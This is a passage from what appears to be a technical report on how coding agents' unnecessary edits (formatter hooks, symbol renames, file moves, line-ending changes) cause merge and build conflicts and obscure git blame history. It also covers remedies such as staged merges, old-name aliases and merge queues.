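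None of these figures is a fair comparison for the agents' 27.67%. The human rates per merge come from merges that people completed, whereas Ogenrwot and Businge's rate comes from pull requests that nobody had merged. The file-level rates have a different denominator, and Xu and colleagues' pairs have no human counterpart among these studies. The 19.8% for same-agent pairs isn't directly comparable to the 16% for human merges, because the first comes from combining two proposals and the second from combining two branches that developers chose to merge. Ogenrwot and Businge plan to collect human pull requests from the same repositories, which would allow a proper comparison.

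### How many conflicts come from unrelated changes

Neither study of agents' pull requests separates the changes that a task needed from the ones it didn't. Size is only a rough proxy for over-editing, so the rise from 10% to about a third doesn't measure the effect of over-editing. Most pull requests that change 50 lines are probably for bigger tasks than those that change two. They may also take longer to review, which gives other people more time to change the same code.

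Goel and colleagues' results suggest that, on average, necessary changes cause most of the conflicts, since most of the agents' code was necessary and many of the extra lines were tests. But a reindented file can count as a single unneeded block, so a small share of unneeded blocks could still cause many conflicts. The share may also differ a lot between teams. A team whose agents reformat every file they open would have far more avoidable conflicts than average.

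Researchers could estimate part of the answer from existing data. Ogenrwot and Businge recorded the two commits behind each simulated merge, so researchers could repeat the 29,609 conflicting merges with Git's whitespace option on, count how many conflicts disappear, and compare the result with Schesch and colleagues' one in eight. For renames and rewritten functions, researchers would have to undo the changes that the tests don't need, as Goel and colleagues did, and then merge again. A smaller edit could have avoided any conflicts that disappear after this step.

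## Formatters, editor settings and line endings

Formatting changes in an agent's pull request may come from the model or from a formatter, a program that lays out code according to fixed rules. An editor or a script can run the formatter. The diff looks the same either way, but the remedy is different, because telling the model to leave the layout alone won't stop a formatter that runs after the model's edit.

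### Where formatting churn comes from

The model itself causes some formatting changes. When it retypes a passage, it may use double quotes in a file that uses single quotes, or wrap a line that the author left long. A targeted edit limits these changes to the lines the model retypes.

An editor that formats files on save can change far more lines. Once enabled, this feature in VS Code formats the entire file by default, according to *Configure VS code to only format changed lines*. If nobody has formatted the file before, saving it after an agent's one-line fix could change most of it.

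Agent harnesses can also run formatters through hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at set points in the agent's work. Anthropic's *Hooks guide* includes a hook that runs Prettier, a formatter for JavaScript and several other languages, on every file Claude Code changes with its editing tools. With Prettier's default settings, this hook changes single-quoted strings to double-quoted ones, and Claude Code shows no message when the hook succeeds. The file text in the model's context may then be out of date, so the agent's next search-and-replace edit can fail.

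Some hooks format more than the edited file. A sample in GitHub's *Automating with hooks* runs `npx prettier --write .`, which formats every file in the project that Prettier supports. Oxc's *Coding agents* suggests telling Codex to run the formatter Oxfmt after changing code, without naming any files. If the project's code already follows the formatter's rules, these commands change only new code. Otherwise, a one-line fix could be accompanied by formatting changes in hundreds of files.

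On the forum for the code editor Cursor, users have reported unwanted formatting changes. These individual reports don't show how common the problem is, and the cause is often unclear. In *How to stop the agent/apply feature from auto formatting a whole file?*, hundreds of lines changed style when the agent applied its code, and the user could hardly tell what the agent had done. Format-on-save seems an unlikely cause, because the user had turned off automatic formatting and saving a file by hand didn't reformat it. A second model may have retyped the code while merging the agent's draft into the file, but there isn't enough information in the post to be sure.

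The cause is clearer in *Cursor reformats code formatted by hook after accepting changes*. The user had opened the parent folder instead of the project folder, so Cursor ignored the project's settings for the formatter Biome. A hook corrected the layout after each edit. But when the user clicked "Accept All", Cursor formatted the code again with the wrong settings, and the hook didn't run after that.

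A hook can also fail to format anything. In *Project-level afterFileEdit hooks not firing in Cloud Agents*, a reply suggests that the cloud agent's machine probably lacked the programs that the user's hook needed, including the Python formatter Ruff. According to Cursor's *Hooks*, the agent carries on by default when a hook fails, and cloud agents load hooks from the project but not from a developer's home directory. Anthropic warns that a hook tied to the editing tools misses files that the agent changes with shell commands.

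An agent's unformatted code causes churn later, when the next person's formatter changes the agent's lines along with their own. *ClangFormat*, a guide for developers of the 3D graphics program Blender, gives this as the reason everyone must format code before committing it.

A developer can check whether the formatter would make unrelated changes by running it on a clean copy of the project before the agent starts. If files change, the same changes could appear in the agent's diff.

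### Formatting everything or only the changed lines

A team can run one formatter over all of its code, or format only the lines that each change touches.

Formatting every file works because the same formatter version with the same settings always gives the same output for the same input, and it should change nothing when run on its own output. Once every file is formatted, the formatter removes most layout differences introduced by the model or by someone's editor, so the diff shows the real edit plus any nearby lines that had to be rewrapped. A formatter doesn't reverse other unrelated rewrites, such as a renamed variable or a loop replaced with `sum`.

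These benefits depend on converting the whole code base first. Until then, the first person to edit and format a file gets a large formatting diff mixed with their own change. Asking everyone to format the files they edit spreads the conversion over months of unrelated pull requests, each of which can conflict with someone else's work.

*RFC 69*, a proposal for the geographic data library GDAL, aims to avoid unrelated formatting changes by reformatting the code once. The plan covers both the main branch and the current stable version, which makes it easier to copy fixes between them. Afterwards, a commit hook formats new code and an automated check rejects anything unformatted. That check would also catch unformatted code from an agent whose own formatting hook had failed.

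Everyone also needs the same version of the formatter, because two versions can lay out the same code differently. If Ana's version wraps a line and the agent's rejoins it, the line may change every time one of them edits the file. According to Blender's planning notes, clang-format, a formatter for C, C++ and related languages, sometimes gives different results in different versions. The project's `make format` command therefore checks for a suitable version before it runs. The safest choice is to record an exact version in the repository along with the settings, and to install that version on the agent's machine too, because a minimum version still allows newer ones that may format code differently.

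A team can still upgrade its formatter, but it should treat this as another conversion. In *CMake C++ coding style transition*, King announced an automatic conversion of the build tool CMake's code before a release freeze, so that nobody would have to adapt the release's fixes to the old style. Kitware's *Revise C++ coding style using clang-format-18* (2025) records the project's later conversion to a new style.

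The alternative is to leave old code alone. Bitcoin Core's *Developer Notes* ask contributors to use the new style in their patches even if the surrounding code looks different, and not to submit patches that only change style. They recommend a script, `clang-format-diff`, that formats just the lines in a patch. This suits code that nobody has formatted before, especially if many people have open branches, because no single commit disrupts all of them. The drawback is that one file can contain two styles for years.

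In VS Code, setting `editor.formatOnSaveMode` to `modifications` limits formatting to lines that differ from the version in the repository. `modificationsIfAvailable` does the same, but formats the whole file if the project has no version control. Both settings need a formatter that can format part of a file. Prettier, Black, Ruff and clang-format can do this, though a formatter may extend the range to avoid formatting only part of a statement. If Ana and an agent share a working copy, her uncommitted lines also count as modified, so saving the agent's fix could reformat her work too.

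Formatting only the changed lines is harder to maintain with agents, because every editor and hook has to detect which lines changed. Anthropic's sample hook, for example, runs Prettier on the whole file. A team that can tolerate reformatting its codebase once will probably have less trouble formatting whole files.

### Taking an open branch across a reformat

A conversion is itself a huge formatting change, so it conflicts with almost every open branch. Suppose the team uses Ruff to switch the whole project to two-space indentation while Ana's rounding change is still on her branch. The reformat changes lines 2 to 6 of `invoice.py`, and Ana has also changed line 6, so merging her branch directly causes a conflict.

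Ana can avoid it by merging in stages. Here `R` stands for the reformat commit and `P` for the commit just before it:

```
git merge P                    # 1. take everything before the reformat
git checkout R -- ruff.toml    # 2. take the team's formatter settings
ruff format .
git commit -a -m "Run the team's formatter"
git merge -s ours R            # 3. record the reformat, keep Ana's files
git merge main                 # 4. take everything since
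```

Step 1 can produce ordinary conflicts, which Ana has to resolve in the old layout. In step 2, she runs the version of Ruff that the team used for `R`, and line 6 becomes `  return round(s, 2)`. Step 3 adds the reformat to her branch's history without changing her files. In step 4, the merge base is therefore `R`, which already has the new layout. Ana's version of `invoice.py` differs from `R` only in line 6, and the main branch differs from `R` only in what people have changed since.

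Before step 4, Ana can run `git diff R` to check the result. The diff should show only her own changes. Differences in files she never touched may mean she used another version of Ruff or the wrong settings.

Step 3 is safe only if `R` contains nothing but the formatter's output and its settings. Git's documentation warns that the `ours` strategy discards everything the other side did. If somebody had also fixed a bug by hand in `R`, Ana's branch would lack the fix, and Git would treat its absence as her change. Merging her branch into main would then bring the bug back. In the LLVM forum thread *RFC: clang-format all the things!*, a contributor suggests the same shortcut for a pure reformat, which is to keep your own version of the file and format it.

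Blender's published recipe also starts by merging `P`, but it runs the formatter later. It next merges `R` with the options `-Xignore-all-space -Xours`, runs the formatter, adds the result to the merge commit and then merges the main branch. Unlike `-s ours`, `-Xours` favors the developer's text only where the two sides conflict, so hand edits elsewhere in `R` survive, as does a new settings file.

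However, Blender's order can lose imports. If the formatter sorts them, Git may remove an import from its old position but fail to insert it at the new one because of a conflict there. Ignoring whitespace can also leave mixed indentation, as in the earlier Python merge, and then the formatter can't parse the file. Formatting first is safer for `invoice.py`.

Some developers rebase instead, reapplying their commits one at a time on top of the newer code. Git then swaps the two sides, so "ours" refers to the code underneath and "theirs" to the developer's commits. Blender's script for automating the recipe therefore uses `-Xtheirs` for a rebase. The commands in Blender's guide use `-Xours` for both merges and rebases, which in a rebase would favor the reformatted text over the developer's edits wherever they conflict. The script's option is also the right one for a rebase done by hand.

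*Formatting conflicts* has similar instructions for contributors to SWE-agent, a coding agent. A reformat in May 2024 changed almost every file in its repository. Contributors copy the new settings, rebase with `-Xtheirs` and run the formatter after each commit. The command also applies what Ruff calls unsafe fixes, which can change how a program behaves, so contributors should rerun the tests.

Another solution is to format every version of a file before merging it. LLVM provides a script that does this for libc++, its C++ standard library. When Git needs to merge a file, the script runs clang-format on the merge base and on both branches' versions, then compares them. All three now have the same layout, so only real edits can conflict. Each contributor has to install the script, and the formatter has to be able to handle all three versions.

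In 2018, Mozilla used a tool with a similar purpose for Firefox, whose code was then in Mercurial, another version-control system. *Upcoming changes to our C++ Coding Style* (Akhgari, 2018) announced that the project would format its C++ code automatically to make developers more productive. *Mercurial's format source extensions* (David, 2018) describes an extension that records which formatting the team applied to which files and uses that record to leave formatting out of later merges.

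Putting a reformat in its own commit makes it easier to move open branches past it and lets git blame skip it. CMake did this, and King also added an empty commit just before the reformat, with a message explaining how to move an open branch past it.

### Line endings and final newlines

Text files mark the end of each line with invisible characters. Linux and macOS use a line feed (LF), while Windows traditionally uses a carriage return followed by a line feed (CRLF). If a tool saves a CRLF file with LF endings, every line changes, although the file looks the same on screen.

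Green (2025) reported on Cursor's forum that the agent changed line endings in unrelated files during ordinary tasks, so Git listed them as modified. His settings ran Prettier on every save, which could have converted any CRLF files because Prettier writes LF by default. Cursor's staff called the line-ending changes a known issue but did not give a cause. They suggested accepting all of the agent's pending changes as a workaround.

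Whole-file diffs also occur without an agent. In *The problem of automatic formatting*, a user of the editor Rider changed one line, and Git's diff showed the whole file as changed, while Rider's own view did not. Support staff believed the file had mixed line endings.

Git can prevent most of this through a file called `.gitattributes`, which the team commits to the repository:

```
*       text=auto
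*.bat   text eol=crlf
*.png   -text
```

Under the first rule, Git detects text files and stores them with LF endings, whatever endings they have on disk. If an agent on Windows then saves a CRLF file with LF endings, the commit contains no line-ending changes. The second rule gives Windows batch files CRLF endings on every developer's disk, and the third stops Git from converting line endings in images.

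According to Git's manual, `text=auto` doesn't convert files that are already in the repository with CRLF endings. To convert them, the team has to run `git add --renormalize .` once and commit the result. That commit changes every line of the affected files, so it can cause the same conflicts as a reformat.

For these conflicts, Ana doesn't need the staged merge. She can run `git merge -X renormalize main`, or turn on the `merge.renormalize` setting to make this the default. Git then applies the conversion to all three versions of each file before merging them, much as LLVM's script does with formatting. The merged file has consistent endings, whereas `ignore-cr-at-eol` can leave a mixture, because a line with a real edit keeps the ending its author's tool gave it.

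These attributes don't control whether a file ends with a newline. Some editors and most formatters add one if it's missing, and Git counts that as a change to the last line. Ana is editing the last line of `invoice.py`, `return s`. If the original file has no final newline and the agent's tool adds one while the agent is fixing the loop, Ana gets a merge conflict on that line because of an invisible character.

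## Renaming symbols and moving code while other branches are open

Reformatting a file affects only people with edits to it, but renaming a function also affects anyone whose code calls it, including colleagues who have never opened the file that defines it.

Suppose the agent fixes the loop in `invoice.py` and also renames `total` to `invoice_total`. It searches its copy of the project, finds one other file that uses the function, `report.py`, and updates it. Meanwhile another colleague, Ben, has an open branch that adds a new file, `refund.py`:

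```python
from invoice import total

def refund(items, rate):
    return -total(items, rate)
```

The tests pass on both branches, because each branch uses one name consistently.

### A clean merge that breaks the program

Git merges the two branches file by file:

| File | Agent's branch | Ben's branch | Merged project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `invoice.py` | function renamed | unchanged | new name |
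| `report.py` | call updated | unchanged | new name |
| `refund.py` | doesn't exist | added | old name |

The branches didn't change any of the same files, so Git reports success. But `invoice.py` no longer contains `total`, so importing `refund.py` causes an error. Programmers call this a build conflict.

In *Combining Example-Based and Rule-Based Program Transformations to Resolve Build Conflicts*, Towqir, He and colleagues (2025) describe the same pattern in Java and note that Git's merge command doesn't detect it. *Automatic Detection and Resolution of Software Merge Conflicts* (2021) reports 58 conflicts in which one branch added a call to a method and the other renamed, removed or replaced that method or changed its parameters.

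An error on import is easy to find. But if Ben had written `import invoice` and called `invoice.total(items, rate)`, `refund.py` would load normally and fail only when somebody issued a refund. A Java compiler would report the error in both cases.

The outcome is different if Ben edits an existing call. Suppose he changes the line in `report.py` that the agent also updated:

```
base:   amount = total(order.items, 0.2)
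agent:  amount = invoice_total(order.items, 0.2)
Ben:    amount = total(order.items, order.rate)
```

Both branches changed the line, so Git reports a textual conflict. Ben sees the new name and can write `invoice_total(order.items, order.rate)`. That takes him a minute, but he learns of the rename before anybody runs the merged code. If he had added a second call ten lines down, Git would have merged it without a conflict and the call would have failed.

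Correcting the name doesn't always finish the repair. In an example from Towqir and colleagues, based on the Java project hazelcast, one branch renames the class `TypeSerializerConfig` to `SerializerConfig` and changes the text `"type-serializer"` to `"serializer"` in the code that uses it. The other branch adds a file with the old class name and text. If a developer corrects only the class name, the program compiles, but the new file still checks for `"type-serializer"`.

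### How far a rename reaches

Renaming the variable `s` to `subtotal` changes a few lines in one function. Renaming a function changes its definition, every import and every call. Each of those lines can conflict with a colleague's edit, and any new call a colleague writes using the old name will break. People are also more likely to add calls to a function that many files already use, so both risks grow with the number of uses.

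The risk also grows with the number of open branches. Suppose that each open branch has a 5% chance of containing an edit or a new call that the rename disrupts. If the branches are independent, the chance that the rename disrupts at least one of *b* branches is 1 − 0.95^*b*, which is 5% for one branch, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Even if the agent updates every call in its own copy, the other branches can still have the old name.

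*Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring* (Bellur, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) examined 609,000 commits from 100 Java projects and found that related renames often came in groups. An average group had five renames and changed 150 lines in four files. Some are much larger. In one commit to the data-processing system Apache Flink, a developer changed "join hint" to "query hint" in the names of 24 classes, methods, fields and variables, which required updates at 280 places in 39 files.

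Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Refactoring*, counted the kinds of refactoring in 14,998 commits by agents to Java projects. Codex made 89% of the commits. Among refactorings in commits whose messages announced refactoring, the shares were:

| Refactoring | Agents | Developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rename a local variable | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Rename a parameter | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Rename a method | 4.3% | 4.4% |
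| Rename a field | 5.3% | below 4.3% |
| Move a class | 5.3% | below 4.3% |

The developers' figures come from an earlier study of other projects, so small differences may not mean much. Agents renamed local variables and parameters more often than developers did, but in Java those renames don't affect other files. Renaming methods and fields and moving classes can affect other files, and these changes made up about 15% of the agents' refactorings. Five commits accounted for 32% of the moved classes.

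Another 36.6% of all the refactorings that Horikawa and colleagues detected were in commits whose messages didn't mention refactoring. The real share is probably higher, because the study counted words such as "fix", "add" and "change" as mentions of refactoring. A commit called "Fix skipped item" that also renames `total` would count as mentioning it. Ben can't rely on commit messages to find out which names have changed.

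### Three ways to rename

An agent can replace text, use a language server or write a script that transforms the code.

If `total` is being renamed to `invoice_total`, text replacement would also turn `subtotal` into `subinvoice_total`, as would an edit tool that replaces every occurrence. Matching whole words prevents that, but it would still change an unrelated variable called `total` in another file, or the heading "total" in an exported spreadsheet.

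A language server is a program that analyses a project's code for an editor. Its rename command works out which definition each name refers to and changes only the names that refer to the definition being renamed. Go's *Code transformation features* describes the checks in Go's language server. For example, the server rejects a rename that would make an existing reference point to a different variable or leave a type without a method it needs. But a rename can still cause failures at run time if the program looks up names through reflection, which means inspecting its own structure as it runs. Python code such as `getattr(invoice, "total")` has the same problem because the name is inside a string.

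A scripted transformation parses each file and rewrites the code that matches a pattern, so it handles only the cases its author anticipated. A script that looks for `from invoice import total` would miss a file that imports the module as `inv` and calls `inv.total`.

| Where the old name appears | Text replacement | Language-server rename | Scripted transformation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated variable | changes it | leaves it alone | depends on the script |
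| String or reflection | changes it if the text matches | usually misses it | only if the script covers it |
| Configuration or documentation | changes it if the text matches | usually misses it | only if the script covers it |
| Another repository or open branch | misses it | misses it | misses it until someone runs the script there |

The best way to rename a single function is usually to use the language server's rename command, then search the text for the old name. The agent can then check the remaining matches in strings, comments and configuration files one at a time.

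Agents don't necessarily choose the right tool for renaming. In March 2026, VS Code gave agents a rename tool that uses the editor's language support. According to the release notes, Visual Studio Code's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026), agents strongly prefer `grep`, a text-search program that is inferior for this purpose. The notes suggest naming the rename tool in the request. Microsoft (2026) also gave Copilot's agent in Visual Studio, its larger development environment, a tool that lists every reference to a symbol.

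### How well agents rename related symbols

Bellur and colleagues tested a harder task than renaming one function. Given one rename from a developer's commit, an agent had to find the others that belonged with it. On the Flink example, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 6 of the 24 renames and reached 4 of the 39 files. On ten other groups of renames from Flink, it had rename tools but found only 27% of the developers' renames, and only 21% of the renames it made matched the developers'. Because the tasks were different, these results don't show whether the tools helped, but they do show that an agent can have a safe way to carry out renames and still not know which names to change.

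Codex, running the small model GPT-5.4-mini, more often renamed too much than too little. On 157 groups of recent renames, it found 73% of the developers' renames, but only 28% of the renames it made matched theirs. In the file where the developer had started, 53% of its renames matched the developer's, compared with 24.5% in other files. In the worst example, another agent, OpenCode, used a script to replace `doc` with `document` throughout a project and made over 3,700 unnecessary renames.

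Some of the extra renames may have been reasonable. One developer told Bellur and colleagues that they had relied on memory and left the old name in a few places, and the scoring counts such omissions as correct. But the Flink developer chose not to rename public methods such as `getAllJoinHints`, and an agent can't always infer such a choice from the code.

Bellur and colleagues built a tool that asks the developer to accept or reject each rename and turns rejections into a written rule, such as leaving public methods alone. They tested it on 79 groups of renames, simulating the developer's answers from the original commits. Precision was 11% when the tool searched the whole project without feedback. Accepting or rejecting suggestions raised this to 20%, and adding the written rule raised it to 47%. About half of the tool's suggestions are still wrong, so a developer has to check them before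 they reach anyone else's branch.

### Moved and split files

Git doesn't record file moves. A move appears as one deleted file and one new file, and Git infers the connection when it merges. By default, according to its manual, it treats the pair as a rename if they are at least 50% similar. Similarity is roughly the share of the larger file's bytes that are in lines both files share.

Suppose the agent moves `invoice.py` into a folder called `billing` while Ana's rounding change is still on her branch. What happens to her edit depends on what else the agent does to the file:

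| Other changes to the moved file | Similarity | Ana's merge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | Git applies her rounding to the moved file |
| Loop fixed | 79% | Git applies her rounding to the moved file |
| Loop fixed, indentation switched to two spaces | 21% | modify/delete conflict |
| Function rewritten with `sum` | 21% | modify/delete conflict |

Changing the indentation is as harmful here as rewriting the function, because both leave only the first line unchanged. In a 400-line file, rewriting one short function wouldn't prevent the move from being detected, but reindenting the whole file probably would.

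In a modify/delete conflict, one branch has changed a file and the other has deleted it. Git leaves Ana's version of `invoice.py` at the old location, without conflict markers to show how it relates to the new file. If she accepts the deletion, she loses her rounding. If she keeps her file, the project has two versions of `total`, and hers still skips the first item. She has to find `billing/invoice.py` and redo her change there.

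Putting the move and the rewrite in separate commits helps only if Ana merges them separately. She can first merge the commit that only moves the file, which carries her rounding edit to the new location, and then merge the rest. The rewrite may still conflict with her edit, but both versions will be in the same file. If her team squashes each pull request into one commit, she can't merge the two commits separately, so the move should have its own pull request.

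Git's move detection works on whole files. *Are Refactorings to Blame?* (Mahmoudi, Nadi and Tsantalis, 2019) gives an example in which one developer moves a function to another existing file while a colleague adds a line to it in the original. Git shows a conflict with the entire function on one side and nothing on the other. The colleague only needs to add the line to the moved function, but the conflict doesn't show where it is.

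Splitting a file causes a similar problem. If the agent replaces `invoice.py` with two new files, Git can match the old file with at most one of them. Someone has to copy any edit that belongs in the other file by hand.

### Refactorings in merge conflicts

Mahmoudi and colleagues measured how often refactored code turns up in merge conflicts. They repeated 729,060 merges from 2,924 open-source Java repositories and found 36,988 with conflicts in Java files. For each conflicting region, they traced the commits that had changed those lines since the branches split, then used RefactoringMiner to look for 15 types of refactoring. They counted a refactoring as involved if it overlapped with those changes by at least one line.

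Mahmoudi and colleagues found that refactorings were involved in 22% of the conflicting merges and 11% of the individual conflict regions. The researchers couldn't reliably separate refactorings from the other changes in the same commits, so the refactorings may not have caused the conflicts.

Conflicts that involved refactorings appeared to be harder to resolve. Their median region had 12 lines, compared with 7 for other conflicts, although the statistical effect was small. Conflicting merges with refactorings also had a median of five earlier commits for a developer to understand, compared with two for those without. Neither figure measures how long developers took to resolve the conflicts. A large region is more likely to overlap with a refactoring by chance, which could explain part of the difference in size.

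Moving part of a method into a new method was more common in conflicts than in the surrounding commits, while renaming a method or moving a class was less common. Mahmoudi and colleagues suggest that Git's file-move detection prevents some conflicts when classes are moved. The study counts only textual conflicts, so it may miss much of the damage from renaming methods and would not count Ben's broken `refund.py`.

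*On the Influence of Refactoring Types on Merge Effort* (Oliveira, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) examined 91,270 merges in 64 Java projects. It measured merge effort as the number of lines that developers added or removed during the merge itself, beyond the changes already on either branch. This measure can include build conflicts. In the byte-buddy project, for example, one branch changed a field's type and the other shortened its name. Combining the two changes took one new line, so the merge effort was 1.

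By this measure, moving a class was associated with a 431% increase in merge effort and renaming a field with a 400% increase. Moved classes may rank so high because developers also have to correct references in other files. But branches with many refactorings probably contain more changes of every kind, so the 400% figure doesn't mean that renaming one field makes a merge five times as hard. The measure also misses repairs that developers make in a later commit.

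### Keeping the old name for a while

If a rename is worth making, the simplest way to protect Ben's branch is to keep the old name as an alias. The agent adds one line below the function in `invoice.py`:

```python
total = invoice_total  # remove after open branches have merged
```

`refund.py` now works after the merge, and Ben can switch to the new name later. The alias doesn't prevent the textual conflict in `report.py`, since the agent still changed that line. The agent can avoid that conflict by leaving existing calls alone until the open branches have merged. If other repositories use the function, the alias has to stay until their owners have updated their calls.

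An alias doesn't cover every use of a name. Suppose `total` is a method and Ben's branch adds a subclass with its own version. If the rest of the program now calls `invoice_total`, it skips Ben's version without an error. A test that temporarily replaces `total` with a stand-in can fail because the program skips the stand-in too.

Go's tools can help remove the old name. Developers can keep the old function as a short wrapper around the new one, and the language server can replace a call to the wrapper with the code inside it. Developers mark these wrappers with the comment `//go:fix inline`.

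For a moved file, the equivalent is a small file at the old location that imports everything from the new one. This helps Ben but can hurt Ana, because Git looks for moves only among deleted files and `invoice.py` would still exist. The agent can avoid this by adding the small file in a later commit, if Ana merges the move first.

### A rename that others can rerun

Another option is to put the rename in a commit of its own and share the script that made it. Ben can then use the same staged merge as for a reformat. Here `R` is the rename commit and `P` is the commit just before it:

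```
git merge P                   # 1. take everything before the rename
python rename_total.py        # 2. run the same script
git commit -a -m "Rename total to invoice_total"
git merge -s ours R           # 3. record the rename, keep Ben's files
git merge main                # 4. take everything since
```

In step 2, the script updates `refund.py` along with the rest of Ben's code. By step 4 both sides use the new name, so his change to the tax rate in `report.py` merges cleanly. As with a reformat, `R` must contain only the script's output. The script itself has to be in `P` or earlier, because step 3 would discard it along with anything else new in `R`.

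Ben should run the script before he merges the rename, because a language server needs a definition to work from and `total` no longer has one after the merge. Go warns that its rename generally can't repair code that already has type errors. The Go command also identifies a symbol by its position in the file, which may differ on Ben's branch, so a reusable script should first look up the function's position by name.

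### Testing the merged result

A build conflict exists only in the combined code, so the team has to test that code. Suppose Ben's checks pass at nine and the agent's rename reaches the main branch at ten. If Ben merges at eleven without rerunning the checks on the combined code, the main branch breaks even though both pull requests passed.

A merge queue prevents this by testing pull requests in the order they will merge. GitHub's version combines each pull request with the latest main branch and any pull requests ahead of it in the queue, and merges it only if the required checks pass. Ben's pull request would fail, and the main branch would keep working.

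The queue catches only what the checks cover. If no test runs `refund` and Ben used `invoice.total`, his pull request would still pass. A compiler or type checker can usually find such a call without running it. Towqir and colleagues use a program that compares the branches for 57 patterns of conflicting changes, including one branch renaming a method while the other adds a call to it.

Oliveira and colleagues recommend merging early and keeping branches short-lived, which leaves less time for people to write code that uses an old name. Merging Ben's pull request before the agent's rename also helps, because the agent can then take the latest main branch, rerun the rename and update `refund.py` itself. If the rename is merged first, Ben has to repair his branch because of a change he didn't ask for.

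## How churn hides a line's history

The agent's extra changes still affect who Git lists as the author of each line after the branch has merged and the tests pass. In `invoice.py`, the message of the commit that added the tax explains why the whole sum is taxed, and developers usually find that message with `git blame`.

Suppose the file has this history:

| Commit | Message | Lines it wrote |
| --- | --- | --- |
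| `a1` | Add invoice totals | 2, 3, 4 and 6 |
| `b2` | Add tax, on the sum because per-item tax left totals a cent off | 1 and 5 |
| `c3` | Fix loop that skipped the first item | the agent's change |

### How blame assigns each line

Git blame works backwards from the newest version of a file. It at first assigns every line to the newest commit, then compares the file with its version in the parent, the commit just before. Lines that are the same in both pass to the parent, and lines that the newer commit added or changed stay with it. Git repeats this with the parent until no lines are left to pass on.

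If the agent made the one-line fix, only line 3 stays with `c3`:

```
b2  1) def total(items, rate):
a1  2)     s = 0
c3  3)     for i in items:
a1  4)         s += i.price
b2  5)     s = s * (1 + rate)
a1  6)     return s
```

If the agent rewrote the function with `sum`, the result is:

```
b2  1) def total(items, rate):
c3  2)   subtotal = sum(item.price for item in items)
c3  3)   return subtotal * (1 + rate)
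```

`git blame` now attributes the tax calculation to `c3`. According to Git's manual, blame reports nothing about deleted or replaced lines, so the old line 5 has no entry.

The explanation is still in the repository. A developer who suspects that `c3` isn't the origin can run `git blame c3^ -- invoice.py`, which starts from the version before the rewrite, and find `b2` there. But they have to work out which old line corresponds to the new one, and every later rewrite or reformat of the line adds another step.

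### Ignoring whitespace and following moved lines

With the option `-w`, blame ignores whitespace when it compares two versions. If the agent only fixed the loop and switched the file to two-space indentation, line 3 stays with `c3`, where the fix belongs, and line 5 goes back to `b2`. The option doesn't help with the `sum` rewrite, because the text of the lines is different too. In Python, it can also hide the source of a bug. If a commit broke the function by indenting the tax line into the loop and changed nothing else, blame with `-w` would skip that commit.

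`git blame` follows renamed files automatically, but it needs `-M` to detect lines that moved within a file and `-C` to detect lines that came from another file. By default, `-C` requires a matching block to contain at least 40 letters and digits. The original `total` has 52, so blame can trace the function if the agent moves it unchanged into another existing file. If the agent also removes `[1:]` in the same commit, line 3 no longer matches, which leaves blocks of 19 and 21, both too short. `git blame -C20` recovers the second block, including the tax line, but a lower limit also makes chance matches between short, common lines more likely.

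Developers can also search the log for a piece of text. The command `git log -S'(1 + rate)' -- invoice.py` lists the commits that changed how many times `(1 + rate)` occurs in the file. It lists `b2` but not the rewrite, because the rewrite removed one copy and added another. A search for `subtotal * (1 + rate)` would find only the rewrite, so the developer has to guess which part of the line is old.

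### Skipping listed commits

Since 2019, blame has also been able to skip particular commits. The message of the commit that added this feature to Git (Rhoden, 2019) describes the typical use, in which a project keeps a list of its mass reformats and developers can have blame ignore them. The list is a text file with one full commit hash per line. A developer points blame to the file with the setting `blame.ignoreRevsFile`, or skips a single commit with `--ignore-rev`.

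When blame reaches a skipped commit, it passes that commit's changed lines to the parent along with the unchanged ones. It has to guess which old line each changed line came from, and Rhoden warns that there is "no general solution" for this. His first version matched lines by position, so if a skipped commit had swapped two lines, blame would credit each line to the other's author.

Platings (2019), in another patch titled *blame*, replaced this with a comparison of the text. His method breaks each line into pairs of neighbouring characters and counts how many pairs an old line and a new line share. It accepts the clearest match first, then does the same above and below it so that matches stay in order. Platings designed it for formatter output and cautions that it may mislead after more extensive refactoring.

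When applied by hand to the rewrite of `invoice.py`, the method happens to find the right commit for the new tax line. That line, `return subtotal * (1 + rate)`, shares 14 pairs with the old tax line and 8 with `return s`, so blame assigns it to `b2`. But the new `sum` line matches the old `for` line, so blame assigns it to `a1`, the commit that contained the bug. A developer who wants to know why invoice totals went up this month won't find the fix in the blame view.

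Skipping a commit is therefore only safe if the commit contains nothing except churn:

| What `c3` contains | With `-w` | With `c3` skipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-space indentation only | all lines correct | all lines correct |
| The fix and two-space indentation | all lines correct | tax line correct, fix hidden |
| The fix and the `sum` rewrite | no help | tax line correct, fix hidden |

Git can mark lines it reassigned with a question mark and lines it couldn't reassign with an asterisk, but only if the developer turns on those settings. The marks show that a skipped commit changed a line, not whether the change was important.

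Putting the reformat in a separate commit isn't enough if the team squashes each pull request, because squashing combines it with the other changes and git blame's ignore list only accepts whole commits. The reformat then needs its own pull request, and somebody has to add its hash to the list after the merge, because squashing or rebasing creates a new hash.

*AtomicCommitBench* (2026) tests whether agents can undo this kind of squashing. An agent gets a squashed change and the code from before it, and must sort the hunks into a sequence of separate commits. This could separate a fix from a reformat in another file, but it can't separate out the fix inside the `sum` rewrite, which is a single hunk. Changing commits that colleagues have already built on would also disrupt their branches.

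### Finding, undoing and copying a change

`git bisect` searches for the commit that introduced a bug. The developer names a commit where the program worked and a later one where it didn't, and Git repeatedly picks a commit near the middle of the remaining range to test. Searching a thousand commits takes about ten tests. If the search ends on a commit that mixes a faulty line with 500 lines of tidying, the developer still has to find the faulty line. A commit that only reformats code hardly affects the search, because the program behaves the same before and after it.

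Extra changes also make it harder to undo a commit. Suppose the first item on every invoice turns out to be a deposit that the customer has already paid, so skipping it was right, and Ana's rounding is now on the main branch. Running `git revert` on the one-line fix restores `[1:]` and leaves her line unchanged. Reverting the `sum` rewrite requires restoring all the old lines, including the `return` line that Ana has changed, so Git reports a conflict.

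A similar problem arises when a developer copies a fix to an older release, usually with `git cherry-pick`. If the release ends in `return int(s)` where the main branch has `return s`, the one-line fix applies cleanly but the rewrite conflicts. Churn can also cause conflicts when developers copy later fixes by other people. After an agent has switched the main branch to two-space indentation, even a one-line fix to the loop conflicts with the four-space version in the release. GDAL's plan to reformat its stable branch together with its main branch avoids this.

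### Research that traces bugs to their origin

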